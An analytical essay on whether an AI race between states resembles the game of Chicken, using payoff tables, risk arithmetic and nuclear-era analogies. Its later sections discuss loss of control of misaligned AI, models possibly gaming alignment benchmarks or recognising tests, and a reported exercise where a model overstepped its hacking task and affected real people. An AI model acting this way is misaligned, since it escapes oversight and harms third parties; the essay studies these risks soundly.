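# Whether an AI Catastrophe Requires Both Rivals to Race

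## The game of Chicken and the collision it assumes

Chicken is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. In Chicken, each of two parties wants the other to give way, and both suffer their worst outcome if neither does. Cold War strategists used it to think about nuclear crises. It can also describe two states, in practice the United States and China, competing to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. In this model, disaster requires both states to race, just as a head-on crash requires both drivers to keep going, so a state that holds back loses the contest but survives.

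The opposing view is that one reckless project could produce an AI system that nobody can control, and that such a system would ruin the careful state along with the careless one. If so, holding back while a rival races protects a state much less than swerving protects a driver in Chicken.

### Two drivers and four outcomes

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, by the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), gives the standard story. Two drivers race toward each other down the center of a road. If only one swerves, he is called a chicken and the other a hero. If both swerve, each loses a little face. If neither does, they collide. "Better to be a live hero than a live chicken," Oye writes. The story also assumes that a live chicken is better off than a dead driver.

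Put two states in the cars, with racing for driving straight and restraint for swerving. Game theorists write one player's four possible payoffs as T (temptation), R (reward), S (the sucker's payoff) and P (punishment):

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R | S |
| **State races** | T | P |

Chicken is the ordering T > R > S > P. If 4 stands for a state's best outcome and 1 for its worst, and State A's rank comes first in each cell, the game looks like this:

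| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4* |
| **A races** | 4, 2* | 1, 1 |

The asterisks mark the two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. In both, exactly one state races. Each state does best by racing if its rival holds back and by holding back if its rival races, so neither mutual restraint nor mutual racing is an equilibrium. The game doesn't determine which state should yield.

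Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, count a third equilibrium, in which both sides randomize. Ranks are too coarse to calculate it; the payoffs have to measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the rival races with probability x. A state that restrains can expect (1 − x)R + xS, and a state that races can expect (1 − x)T + xP. The two are equal when

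x = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

If the loss from a crash, S − P, is nine times the gain from winning, T − R, each side races one time in ten and they collide one time in a hundred. S − P is how much better off a state is if it swerves rather than races when its rival is racing. If that difference falls to zero, the game is no longer Chicken.

### Three neighboring games

Two comparisons do most of the work in games of this kind. T against R determines what a state should do if its rival restrains, and S against P what it should do if its rival races. Assume that each state is always better off when the other one restrains, and that both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two comparisons then sort the possibilities into four games:

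| | S > P: restrain against a racer | P > S: race against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| **T > R: race against a restrainer** | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **R > T: restrain against a restrainer** | Harmony | Stag hunt |

The prisoner's dilemma has the payoff ordering T > R > P > S. In the story behind the name, two suspects can each inform on the other. If only one informs, that suspect goes free and the other gets the heaviest sentence. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

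| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2* |

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, and both states like it less than mutual restraint. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same ranking of outcomes to public goods such as national defense, which nobody would pay for voluntarily, and gets Chicken by reversing the two worst. That reversal is the only formal difference between the games, and it makes racing together the worst outcome instead of holding back alone.

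In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better by leaving too. Some authors call this game a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4* | 1, 3 |
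| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2* |

In 1978, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applied the stag hunt's ordering of outcomes to weapons. Each side most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition, and last being the only one without arms. Neither hunter wants to cheat a partner who cooperates, so the obstacle to catching the stag is their doubt about each other. Like Chicken, the stag hunt also has a third equilibrium, in which both sides randomize.

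Harmony covers any ordering with R > T and S > P. Restraint is then the best reply to everything. One version, R > T > S > P, looks like this:

| Harmony | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4* | 2, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Oye's example is a free-trade purist, a type "more common on economics faculties than in trade ministries", who thinks open markets are best no matter what other countries do. Oye writes the condition for harmony a little differently, as S > T. What matters is that restraint is always the best reply, which R > T and S > P together guarantee but S > T alone does not. Oye also names Deadlock, which the four-way table leaves out. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the two have nothing to agree on.

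### From Russell to Snyder

The philosopher Bertrand Russell brought the game of Chicken into the nuclear debate in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He compared U.S. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's policy of "brinkmanship" to a sport of "youthful degenerates". Two drivers speed toward each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line. The first to leave the line hears the other shout "Chicken!" as they pass. Russell argued on moral grounds that the boys risk only their own lives, while statesmen playing the same game risk those of hundreds of millions of people, and each side admires its own statesmen for it.

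Russell used Chicken for ridicule, but strategists adopted it for analysis. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books of 1960 and 1966 shaped the field, asked how a state might win such a contest. He and others proposed tactics such as feigning irrationality or giving up control, as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. Theorists also used Chicken to explain how nuclear states avoid confrontation. Zagare and Slantchev point out that largely the same people used the game in both ways, and that the two uses conflict, because one treats the threat of nuclear war as a usable tool and the other assumes that such a war would be absurd.

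Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in Chicken, yet the superpowers mostly restrained themselves. Schelling explained this with the "threat that leaves something to chance": even a small challenge might start an escalation that neither government could stop, so both avoided small challenges. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare 2018) argues that this explanation fails both as logic and as history. Still, Schelling's idea is useful for modeling AI because it treats the crash as a probability that the two sides' choices raise or lower, rather than as a certain result of those choices.

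The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in a 1971 article, *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*. He linked the prisoner's dilemma to the mistrust that drives states to arm, and Chicken to crises, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. Snyder's article appears in the references of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why self-interest might lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

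One rivalry can therefore contain several games, depending on which act counts as defecting. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a numerical example. Building a nuclear arsenal costs a state 1, and a state that has one takes 2 from a rival that has none. The payoffs are then T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which make a prisoner's dilemma. For the decision to launch the weapons, the post assumes that each side can retaliate but that a first strike somewhat weakens the retaliation. It sets the payoffs at 0 when both refrain, −2 for striking alone, −4 when both strike and −5 for being the only one struck, which make a stag hunt. With Snyder's crises included, the Cold War contained three of the four games. Anyone who calls the AI race "Chicken" therefore needs to specify which of the rivals' decisions they mean.

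### What the swerve buys

Once one driver swerves, both are safe, even though the other is still driving recklessly down the white line at full speed, because nobody is left in that car's path. The driver who swerves loses only reputation, which is why facing contempt (S) is better in the story than dying in the collision (P).

The lone-racer risk, q1, is the probability of catastrophe when exactly one side races, and the two-racer risk, q2, is the probability when both do. The difference between them is the added risk from the second racer. The collision assumption is that q1 is zero or close to it and q2 is high, as in the story of the drivers. Under this assumption, all or nearly all of the two-racer risk is added risk.

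Suppose one of the cars carries enough unstable explosive to level the town, and the explosive may go off at speed whether or not the cars collide. This makes the road more dangerous but weakens the case for swerving, because a driver who swerves loses the contest and may die in the explosion anyway. Whether the game is Chicken therefore depends on how much of the danger a driver removes by swerving, not on the total danger. The game can still be Chicken if a lone racer poses some risk, as long as a second racer adds enough risk to keep S above P.

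In Russell's analogy, hundreds of millions of bystanders die if the cars collide, but they survive if either statesman swerves. The objection to Chicken as a model of AI goes further than Russell did. It counts the state that swerved as a bystander too, exposed to whatever the other state does next.

### Racing, restraint and loss of control

A misaligned AI system is one whose aims differ from those its developers meant to give it. Small misalignments are common and mostly harmless, because people notice them and retrain the system or switch it off. Loss of control means people can no longer do that, because the system evades or resists correction and is capable enough to succeed. The LessWrong post on the prisoner's dilemma calls the extreme version "Doom," meaning a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. In the game between two states, a catastrophe is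 a loss of control over a misaligned system that ruins both of them. A war between them is a separate kind of disaster.

A state races when it pushes frontier AI development at the expense of safety in order to be first. It might cut testing short, or press its companies to release systems that their own engineers distrust. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an extreme case, in which a state launches an unfinished and unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) only to keep its rival from deploying first. A state restrains itself when it pauses or slows frontier development for the sake of safety. This excludes a state that falls behind because it lacks chips or money, and one that works carefully at full speed, if that is possible.

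People inside the industry already describe their choice in terms that resemble the drivers'. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summed up the dilemma of AI leaders that September: slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control. In this summary, only pressing ahead risks a loss of control, and a laboratory that slows down loses position, like the driver who swerves on Russell's road. The summary leaves out the possibility that a laboratory slows down and still suffers from a system that somebody else let loose. It would be unfair to read a theory into a news summary, though. Axios also reported that the same leaders want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the whole field, as one would expect from people who worry about other laboratories' systems as well as their own.

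### Who describes AI rivalry as Chicken

Surprisingly few authors explicitly model the AI race as a game of Chicken. The literature on AI coordination included a numerical Chicken game by 2018, as one of several candidate models, but more recent game-theoretic work on the AI race mostly uses other models.

The clearest recent use of the label is in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 AI models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on six classic games. *GT-HARMBENCH* matches brinkmanship to Chicken, capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. "Brinkmanship" describes a style of confrontation but doesn't specify what the crash would be. The sample prisoner's dilemma is more specific. A defense minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons, and the worst outcome is to accept them while the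 rival quietly accelerates. If both accelerate, they live with a constant risk of misfires, but each is less exposed than if it alone had held back. The payoff for mutual acceleration (P) is therefore higher than the payoff for holding back alone (S), so the minister has no reason to swerve.

These assignments are weak evidence about the real AI race. Cobben and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, decide which games could plausibly capture each of some 1,600 catalogued AI risks, and told it to be inclusive. It assigned about three games to each of the 604 risks that involved real strategic interaction, then wrote scenarios to fit them. Two human annotators sorted 30 of the scenarios and agreed on 26, which indicates that a reader can recognize the intended game in the text, but not that the world has the same payoffs. Behavior did differ between games. On average, the models took the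 action that was best for both sides together in 77 percent of Chicken scenarios and 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because in Chicken an outcome in which one side concedes often ties with mutual restraint.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) also describes a car crash, but its passengers share one car, fight over the steering wheel, and go off a cliff before they arrive anywhere. The disaster, which Young expressly contrasts with misaligned AI, comes from the competition to develop AGI and could happen long before AGI exists. The analogy only partly matches Chicken. A passenger who lets go of the wheel ends the fight, but is still in the car and has to live with the other passenger's driving.

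Other writers use games related to Chicken. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, and finds that cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argues for a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. The LessWrong post gets a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is low and a stag hunt when it is higher, but never Chicken. The Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other side will get it first. It doesn't name a game, but a state in that position ranks P above S, meaning that it would rather share the danger than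 hold back while its rival races.

"The danger of the AI race" can refer to different disasters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates three of them for the United States: losing the race, provoking a conflict that might turn nuclear, and a result in which AI itself wins and all of humanity loses. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish great-power war from loss of control. Chicken fits the war reasonably well. A state that backs down in a crisis over AI usually avoids the fighting but weakens its position, and the nuclear strategists' reasoning applies with little change.

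Chicken is a much less obvious fit for loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which borrows openly from nuclear deterrence, holds that if a state racing ahead loses control of its AI, other states' survival is at stake, and it expects them to sabotage that state's AI project first. They would have no need to do so if staying out of the race kept them safe, as swerving does in Chicken.

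## Four ways in which danger can depend on the number of racers

Anyone who pictures an AI catastrophe as a head-on car crash assumes answers to three separate questions: how many states must race before disaster becomes possible, whom the disaster harms, and whether rivalry triggers it or only makes each project more careless. A head-on crash takes two moving cars, injures the people inside them, and could not happen without the contest that put them on the same road.

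### Three questions in one picture

We can infer little about how many victims a disaster will have from how many racers it requires. A driver alone on the road can skid into a ditch and injure one person. The car full of explosives also needs only one driver, but it can destroy the whole town. In Russell's version of Chicken, the disaster requires two reckless statesmen and kills hundreds of millions of people who had no say.

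AI could go wrong in any of these ways. A faulty system that wrecks only its developer's power grid is like the ditch, and a loss of control that ruins both states is like the explosive. A state that holds back remains exposed only if its rival's project could fail without any competition and the damage would cross the border.

The role of rivalry is harder to determine. Katzke and Futerman discuss two dangers that show the difference between a trigger and a cause, one of which is war. They assume that superintelligence would let its owner prevent an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons, so an enemy that sees a superintelligence project nearing completion has reason to attack the data centers and chip factories first. Rivalry triggers this war, because without an adversary nobody would attack.

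The other danger is loss of control, which can arise within a single project even without a competitor. Developers may specify the wrong goals, or the system may learn something other than the goals they specified, and a capable system with almost any goal may seek power to achieve it. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivalry increases this danger because it draws resources away from research on control and tempts states to take quicker and riskier routes. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

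The war they describe requires two states, but only one has to race. The other, which has no project, attacks it. They allow that an adversary might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself, in which case a second racer would remove one motive for war. The number of racers is therefore a poor guide to the risk of war, and the probabilities below cover only loss of control.

If rivalry triggers a danger, a state can remove the danger by ending the rivalry, even if it has to lose to do so. Giving up the race only reduces a danger that rivalry worsens but does not cause.

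### The four patterns in numbers

The lone-racer risk (q1) and the two-racer risk (q2) cover the whole contest rather than a single year. A catastrophe is an accident that ruins both states, so accidents that ruin only one don't count. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that there is no catastrophe if neither state races, and that both are equally careful, so q1 is the same whichever of them races alone.

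The table gives an invented example of each pattern, with q2 always at 36 percent.

| Pattern | q1 | q2 | Added risk (q2 − q1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision only | 0% | 36% | 36 points |
| Winner only | 36% | 36% | 0 points |
| Independent chances | 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| Rivalry pressure | 10% | 36% | 26 points |

We can't tell which row is correct just from knowing that a two-state race carries a 36 percent chance of ruin. But a state that drops out removes all of that danger in the first row and none in the second.

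**Collision only** is the collision assumption in its strictest form, with q1 at exactly zero.

**Winner only** applies if the first finished system determines the outcome for both states. Either it escapes control and ruins both, or it works and its owner can stop every other project. A second racer may change who finishes first, and when, but if both racers are equally careful, the chance that the winning system is misaligned stays the same, so q1 = q2.

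This result changes if one racer is more careful than the other. Suppose a reckless rival's system would go wrong 50 percent of the time and a more careful state's system would go wrong 22 percent of the time, and that each is equally likely to finish first if both race. The risk is then 50 percent if the rival races alone and 36 percent if both race, so the careful state lowers the risk by racing. This is an argument for racing, but it only works if the careful state judges its own care correctly and stays careful under competition.

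**Independent chances** applies if both projects finish and either could cause the catastrophe. The world escapes only if both turn out well, so

q2 = 1 − (1 − q1)².

If q1 is 20 percent, both projects turn out well with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 36 percent. The second project adds q1(1 − q1) to the risk, because its failure makes a difference only if the first project hasn't already failed. A second racer nearly doubles the danger when racing is fairly safe, for example from 1 percent to 1.99 percent, but can add little when racing is already very dangerous. If q1 is 90 percent, q2 is 99 percent.

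Independence is a strong assumption. Two projects that train similar systems by similar methods may share blind spots. If they would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the second adds no risk and q2 equals q1.

**Rivalry pressure** applies if competition makes projects less careful. In the table's example, a lone racer takes time for testing and has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With a competitor close behind, each project skips some tests and its chance rises to 20 percent, so the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 36 percent. If both had stayed as careful as a lone racer, that chance would have been 19 percent. Of the 26 added percentage points, 9 therefore come from having a second project and 17 from both projects being less careful.

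Competitive pressure can also increase the danger when only the winner's failure matters. If a lone racer has a 10 percent chance of failure and competition raises the winner's chance to 20 percent, the race adds 10 percentage points of risk, all because the winner is less careful. In either version, a state that withdraws gives its rival time to be careful, though the rival may not use it.

### Cuba: a danger that took two

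The Cuban missile crisis fits the collision well. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The crisis eased when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. President John F. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately told the Soviets that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

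In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments had to keep pressing for the quarrel to lead to nuclear war. Khrushchev lost prestige by retreating, but his retreat made Soviet cities safer as well as American ones. If Kennedy had backed down instead, both countries would probably have avoided that war too, because either side could end the quarrel by giving way. A small risk of accidental war remained after one side yielded.

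The Cuban missile crisis differs from an AI race in what happens when one side yields. Once Khrushchev began withdrawing the missiles, the United States had no reason to attack and lifted its blockade, so his concession stopped the dangerous activity on both sides. A state that pauses its AI program doesn't stop its rival, which may continue building the system that people fear.

### The atomic test: a danger that took one

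During the Second World War, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, another leader of the American atomic bomb project. Oppenheimer was worried that a bomb might get hot enough to fuse hydrogen nuclei in the oceans or nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the energy released set off more fusion, the reaction might spread around the planet.

Compton's reaction became famous through a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Compton told her it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Katzke and Futerman call this ranking an extreme position. In their model, a state cares most about its own survival, and it counts both human extinction and falling under an enemy's total power as the worst case.

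The project went on anyway. According to the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and felt they had to continue while trying to calculate the risk. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped if the calculated chance of igniting the planet had exceeded about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. After the story resurfaced in 1975, the physicist Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, wrote that there had never been any such probability because ignition is "simply impossible". Ball also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

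The physics supported Bethe. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists found that a patch of air, however hot, would lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it. So the case isn't evidence that lone projects are dangerous, but it is useful because the people involved had to reason about a danger that one project alone could pose to everyone.

Germany was close to being the restrained state in this case, though not for safety reasons. By 1942 it had mostly given up on a bomb because its scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war. If the atmosphere had been flammable, giving up its own bomb would not have saved Germany from the American test. Hitler seems to have understood the general danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler was unhappy at the thought of the earth under his rule turning into a glowing star.

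A second bomb project would have added almost nothing to this danger. If air could sustain the reaction, the first hot enough bomb would have ignited it, whoever built the bomb; otherwise, no number of bombs could have. Given what the scientists knew before the calculations, q1 and q2 were practically the same, as in the winner-only pattern. Fear of a German bomb made the scientists readier to continue before they had settled the question, though rivalry did not create the possibility of ignition.

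Loss of control differs from ignition in two ways. The scientists could use what they knew about nuclei and radiation to calculate before the test whether the air would ignite, and could deliberately overestimate the danger wherever they were unsure. No comparable calculation exists for a future AI system's aims. The second difference is that developers' care may well affect whether their system is safe, whereas no amount of care could change whether air burns. One laboratory's success would therefore not prove that the next laboratory's system was safe.

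### Nuclear winter: an attack that needs no reply

In the 1980s, climate scientists gave a reason to think that one side's nuclear attack might be enough to cause a disaster, even though an exchange of missiles takes two. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and the resulting cold and darkness, which they called nuclear winter, would destroy harvests far from the fighting.

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated that a convincing first strike on the other superpower's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. The threshold for a climatic catastrophe was, very roughly, between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The attacker could therefore destroy itself even if its victim never fired back. Sagan imagined its victory lasting ten days, until winds carried the nuclear winter to its own country. Countries outside the conflict would suffer too, and he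 named India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as places that could collapse without being bombed.

Ten years later, Sagan and Turco (1993), in *Nuclear Winter in the Post-Cold War Era*, still held that a massive attack would probably "boomerang" on the aggressor. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, made the same argument about the smaller arsenals that the United States and Russia planned to keep under the New START treaty. The title is a play on "mutual assured destruction", the doctrine that each side deters the other through its ability to retaliate. Robock and Toon also considered a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, and cited studies in which such a war reduced farm output in parts of the United States and China by about 20 percent for four years and 10 percent for a decade.

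Because the harm depends on a threshold, the same weapons can cause it with one attacker or two, depending on how many are fired. Suppose that 1,000 warheads are enough to cause a nuclear winter. If each side fires 600, neither attack causes it alone but the two together do, as in the collision pattern. If one side fires 2,500, its attack is enough by itself. A reply would make the winter worse, but it would happen either way.

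Self-assured destruction is best treated as a serious possibility rather than an established fact, because scientists still dispute how far to trust the climate predictions. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties about what would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. It also noted that many earlier studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of large warheads, far beyond present stockpiles. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists broadly agree the planet would cool substantially if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects, while those at the American weapons laboratories have generally doubted them.

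Like loss of control, nuclear winter would harm neutral countries too, because they couldn't escape the smoke. But a nuclear attacker's weapons do what its government ordered, and the smoke is a side effect that scientists can warn about beforehand. Sagan hoped such warnings would make a first strike less attractive. A state racing to build AI doesn't intend to lose control and may believe its system will be safe, so a warning about what happens after a failure may not deter it. The damage from smoke also varies in degree, and a 20 percent fall in harvests is far from ruin, whereas catastrophe in the model used here is all or nothing.

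### Interdependent security and the unscreened bag

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. According to *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002), the bag containing the bomb started in Malta and reached the flight in London through Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at either transfer. An airline that carefully screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline accepted. Kunreuther and Heal studied how this risk affects an airline's incentive to screen.

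They imagine two identical airlines. Screening costs c and completely removes the risk from an airline's own bags. Without screening, an airline has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, at a loss of L. There is also a probability that a bomb from an unscreened airline ends up on the other airline's plane. Call it k. (Kunreuther and Heal write it as q, which already has another meaning here.) They use p = 0.2, k = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185, which gives airline A these expected costs:

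| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | c = 185 | c + kL = 285 |
| **A does not screen** | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)kL = 280 |

If B screens, A should screen too, because its costs are 185 with screening and 200 without. If B doesn't screen, A shouldn't either, because its costs are 285 with screening and 280 without. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to. A ranks the four outcomes in the same order as a player in the stag hunt does.

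The general condition comes from comparing the two entries in the right-hand column. Against an airline that doesn't screen, screening is worthwhile only if

c < pL(1 − k).

If the other airline does screen, the condition is c < pL. The factor (1 − k) accounts for the chance that the other airline's bomb destroys the plane anyway, which would waste the airline's own precautions. In the example, screening is worth 200 to an airline whose partner screens and 180 to one whose partner doesn't, so at a cost of 185 it is worthwhile only if the partner screens.

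This result depends on Kunreuther and Heal's explicit assumption that two failures do no more damage than one. If losses added up, screening would be worth pL whatever the other airline did. The assumption is a simplification for airlines, but it suits an AI catastrophe well, since a second catastrophe can hardly make things worse for two states that the first has already ruined.

To apply the model to two states, let racing be the failure to screen, and let p be the chance that a racing state's project goes wrong. A loss of control in either state ruins both, so a racing state's failure is as likely to harm its rival as itself, and k = p. The condition becomes c < p(1 − p)L. Here p(1 − p) is the added risk in the pattern of independent chances, which is the danger a state removes by holding back while its rival races.

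When p, the chance of failure, is 20 percent, holding back removes 20 percentage points of risk if the rival also holds back and 16 if the rival races. When p is 90 percent, it removes 90 points if the rival holds back but only 9 if the rival races. Once p passes 50 percent, further increases reduce the amount of risk that holding back removes when the rival races.

Airlines and states differ in ways that limit how well the model applies to states. An airline pays a known fee for screening and isn't harmed when its competitor saves that money. A state that holds back may become less secure, and how much less depends on what its rival gains. Holding back may also harm one state much more than the other. Kunreuther and Heal show that when two airlines' screening costs are very different, one may screen while the other doesn't. In their example, this happens if screening costs one of them more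 than 200 and the other less than 180. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to parties that differ and gives conditions under which one party's decision to protect itself can tip others into doing the same.

The basic model also treats p and k as fixed. This is reasonable for airlines, since one airline doesn't become worse at handling luggage because a competitor has stopped screening. But two AI projects might well become more careless because each is watching the other. A state that stays in the race would then increase the danger from its rival's project as well as its own.

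## Whether one reckless project could cause a catastrophe alone

In the airline model, p is the chance that one project goes wrong. If p is close to zero for a state racing alone, the collision assumption holds and a state that swerves is safe. People who have studied the question for years put the danger anywhere from negligible to nearly certain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the high end. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they hold that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the builder is American or Chinese, or on whether anyone else is trying. The book includes a story in which a single company trains a fictional system, Sable, and then loses control of it. On this view, the lone-racer risk (q1) is close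 to 100 percent if the racer finishes, and holding back would not save the people of a rival state.

One can believe much less than this and still reject the collision assumption. The weaker claim is that one project could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and it has five steps:

1. One project builds a system powerful enough to overcome people who resist it.
2. The system is misaligned.
3. The project fails to notice this, or fails to contain the system.
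4. The harm crosses the border.
5. Nobody else stops the system in time.

On this route to catastrophe, q1 is the probability that all five steps happen when exactly one state races. The probability of each step has to be estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened, because the steps are connected. For example, a system capable enough for the first step is probably also good at passing the tests meant to prevent the third.

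### Power enough to overcome resistance

The usual explanation for how one project gets so far ahead is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, each generation helps build a better one, and progress speeds up. The extreme version is called an intelligence explosion.

Katzke and Futerman start from the belief, held by advocates of racing, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all the others. Unlike nuclear weapons, which people have to fire, a superintelligence could act on its own, and that is part of what would make it useful to an army. Katzke and Futerman don't argue that a single project will cause a catastrophe, but if a state lost control of the superintelligence it built, it would face a system that can, by assumption, defeat any military on Earth.

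The same assumption also makes losing control more likely, in their view. To outclass every other military and AI system of its time, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods of control that worked before the improvement might not work after it, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. Someone who wants to race for military dominance therefore can't easily dismiss the danger, since the case for racing rests on the same assumption. But the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

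There are good reasons to doubt that one reckless project could cause a catastrophe alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, picture AI progress as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which the leader can dominate even a rival one level behind. Perhaps no single level gives that advantage, and a state would have to be at, say, level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. Such a lead is hard to build. If computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead, and a follower can also train its systems on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

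These points are strong evidence against a leader pulling away in a close race, but weaker evidence in the situation q1 describes, where the other state has stopped. Katzke and Futerman accept that even gradual progress could give one state a decisive advantage if it developed superintelligence unimpeded. They think this unlikely because other states would start their own projects or interfere, but a restrained state has given up the first option. A gap of 15 levels is far-fetched between two racing states, but less so if one of them stopped at level 15 some years ago. That state could steal the leader's model, but developing it further would mean rejoining the race.

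Gradual progress can also be fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's evidence on how far AI was automating the company's own research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Progress is also getting harder to measure, since ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to show how capable they are. The feedback loop may therefore have begun, but nobody has shown that it leads to a system that can defeat armies.

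### Aims that nobody intended

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want. They don't specify its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the differences will affect how a system behaves once it is powerful enough to have options it never had in training. They think it would take extraordinary luck for its aims to be compatible with human survival.

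One objection is that today's models mostly do what people ask, and that developers learn from each generation how to train the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all its behavior without the company knowing. The company bases this partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, advocates of racing go further and argue that if researchers need very capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, then slowing down delays the solution to misalignment as well as the danger.

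Yudkowsky and Soares reply that all this experience comes from systems too weak to take over. A developer can retrain a weak system that misbehaves, but not one that has already taken over. Anthropic lists milder versions of this worry among its report's limitations. Models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may realize more often than the company believes that they are being tested. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

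Some misalignment is already visible. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used in the company's general-release models were off.

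A system that oversteps its limits to finish an assigned task is misaligned, but much less seriously than one with hidden aims that conflict with human survival. Still, a developer that can't reliably keep a model within the bounds of an exercise can't yet vouch for the aims of a much more capable system.

### Noticing the problem and containing it

A careful project might find the fault and stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show what this requires. In the model, a project is safe as long as its capability frontier (how powerful its systems are) stays below its safety range (how powerful a system it can handle safely). The project needs risk evaluation to determine both levels, and capability restraint to stop before the frontier passes the safety range. A warning achieves little if the project can't stop.

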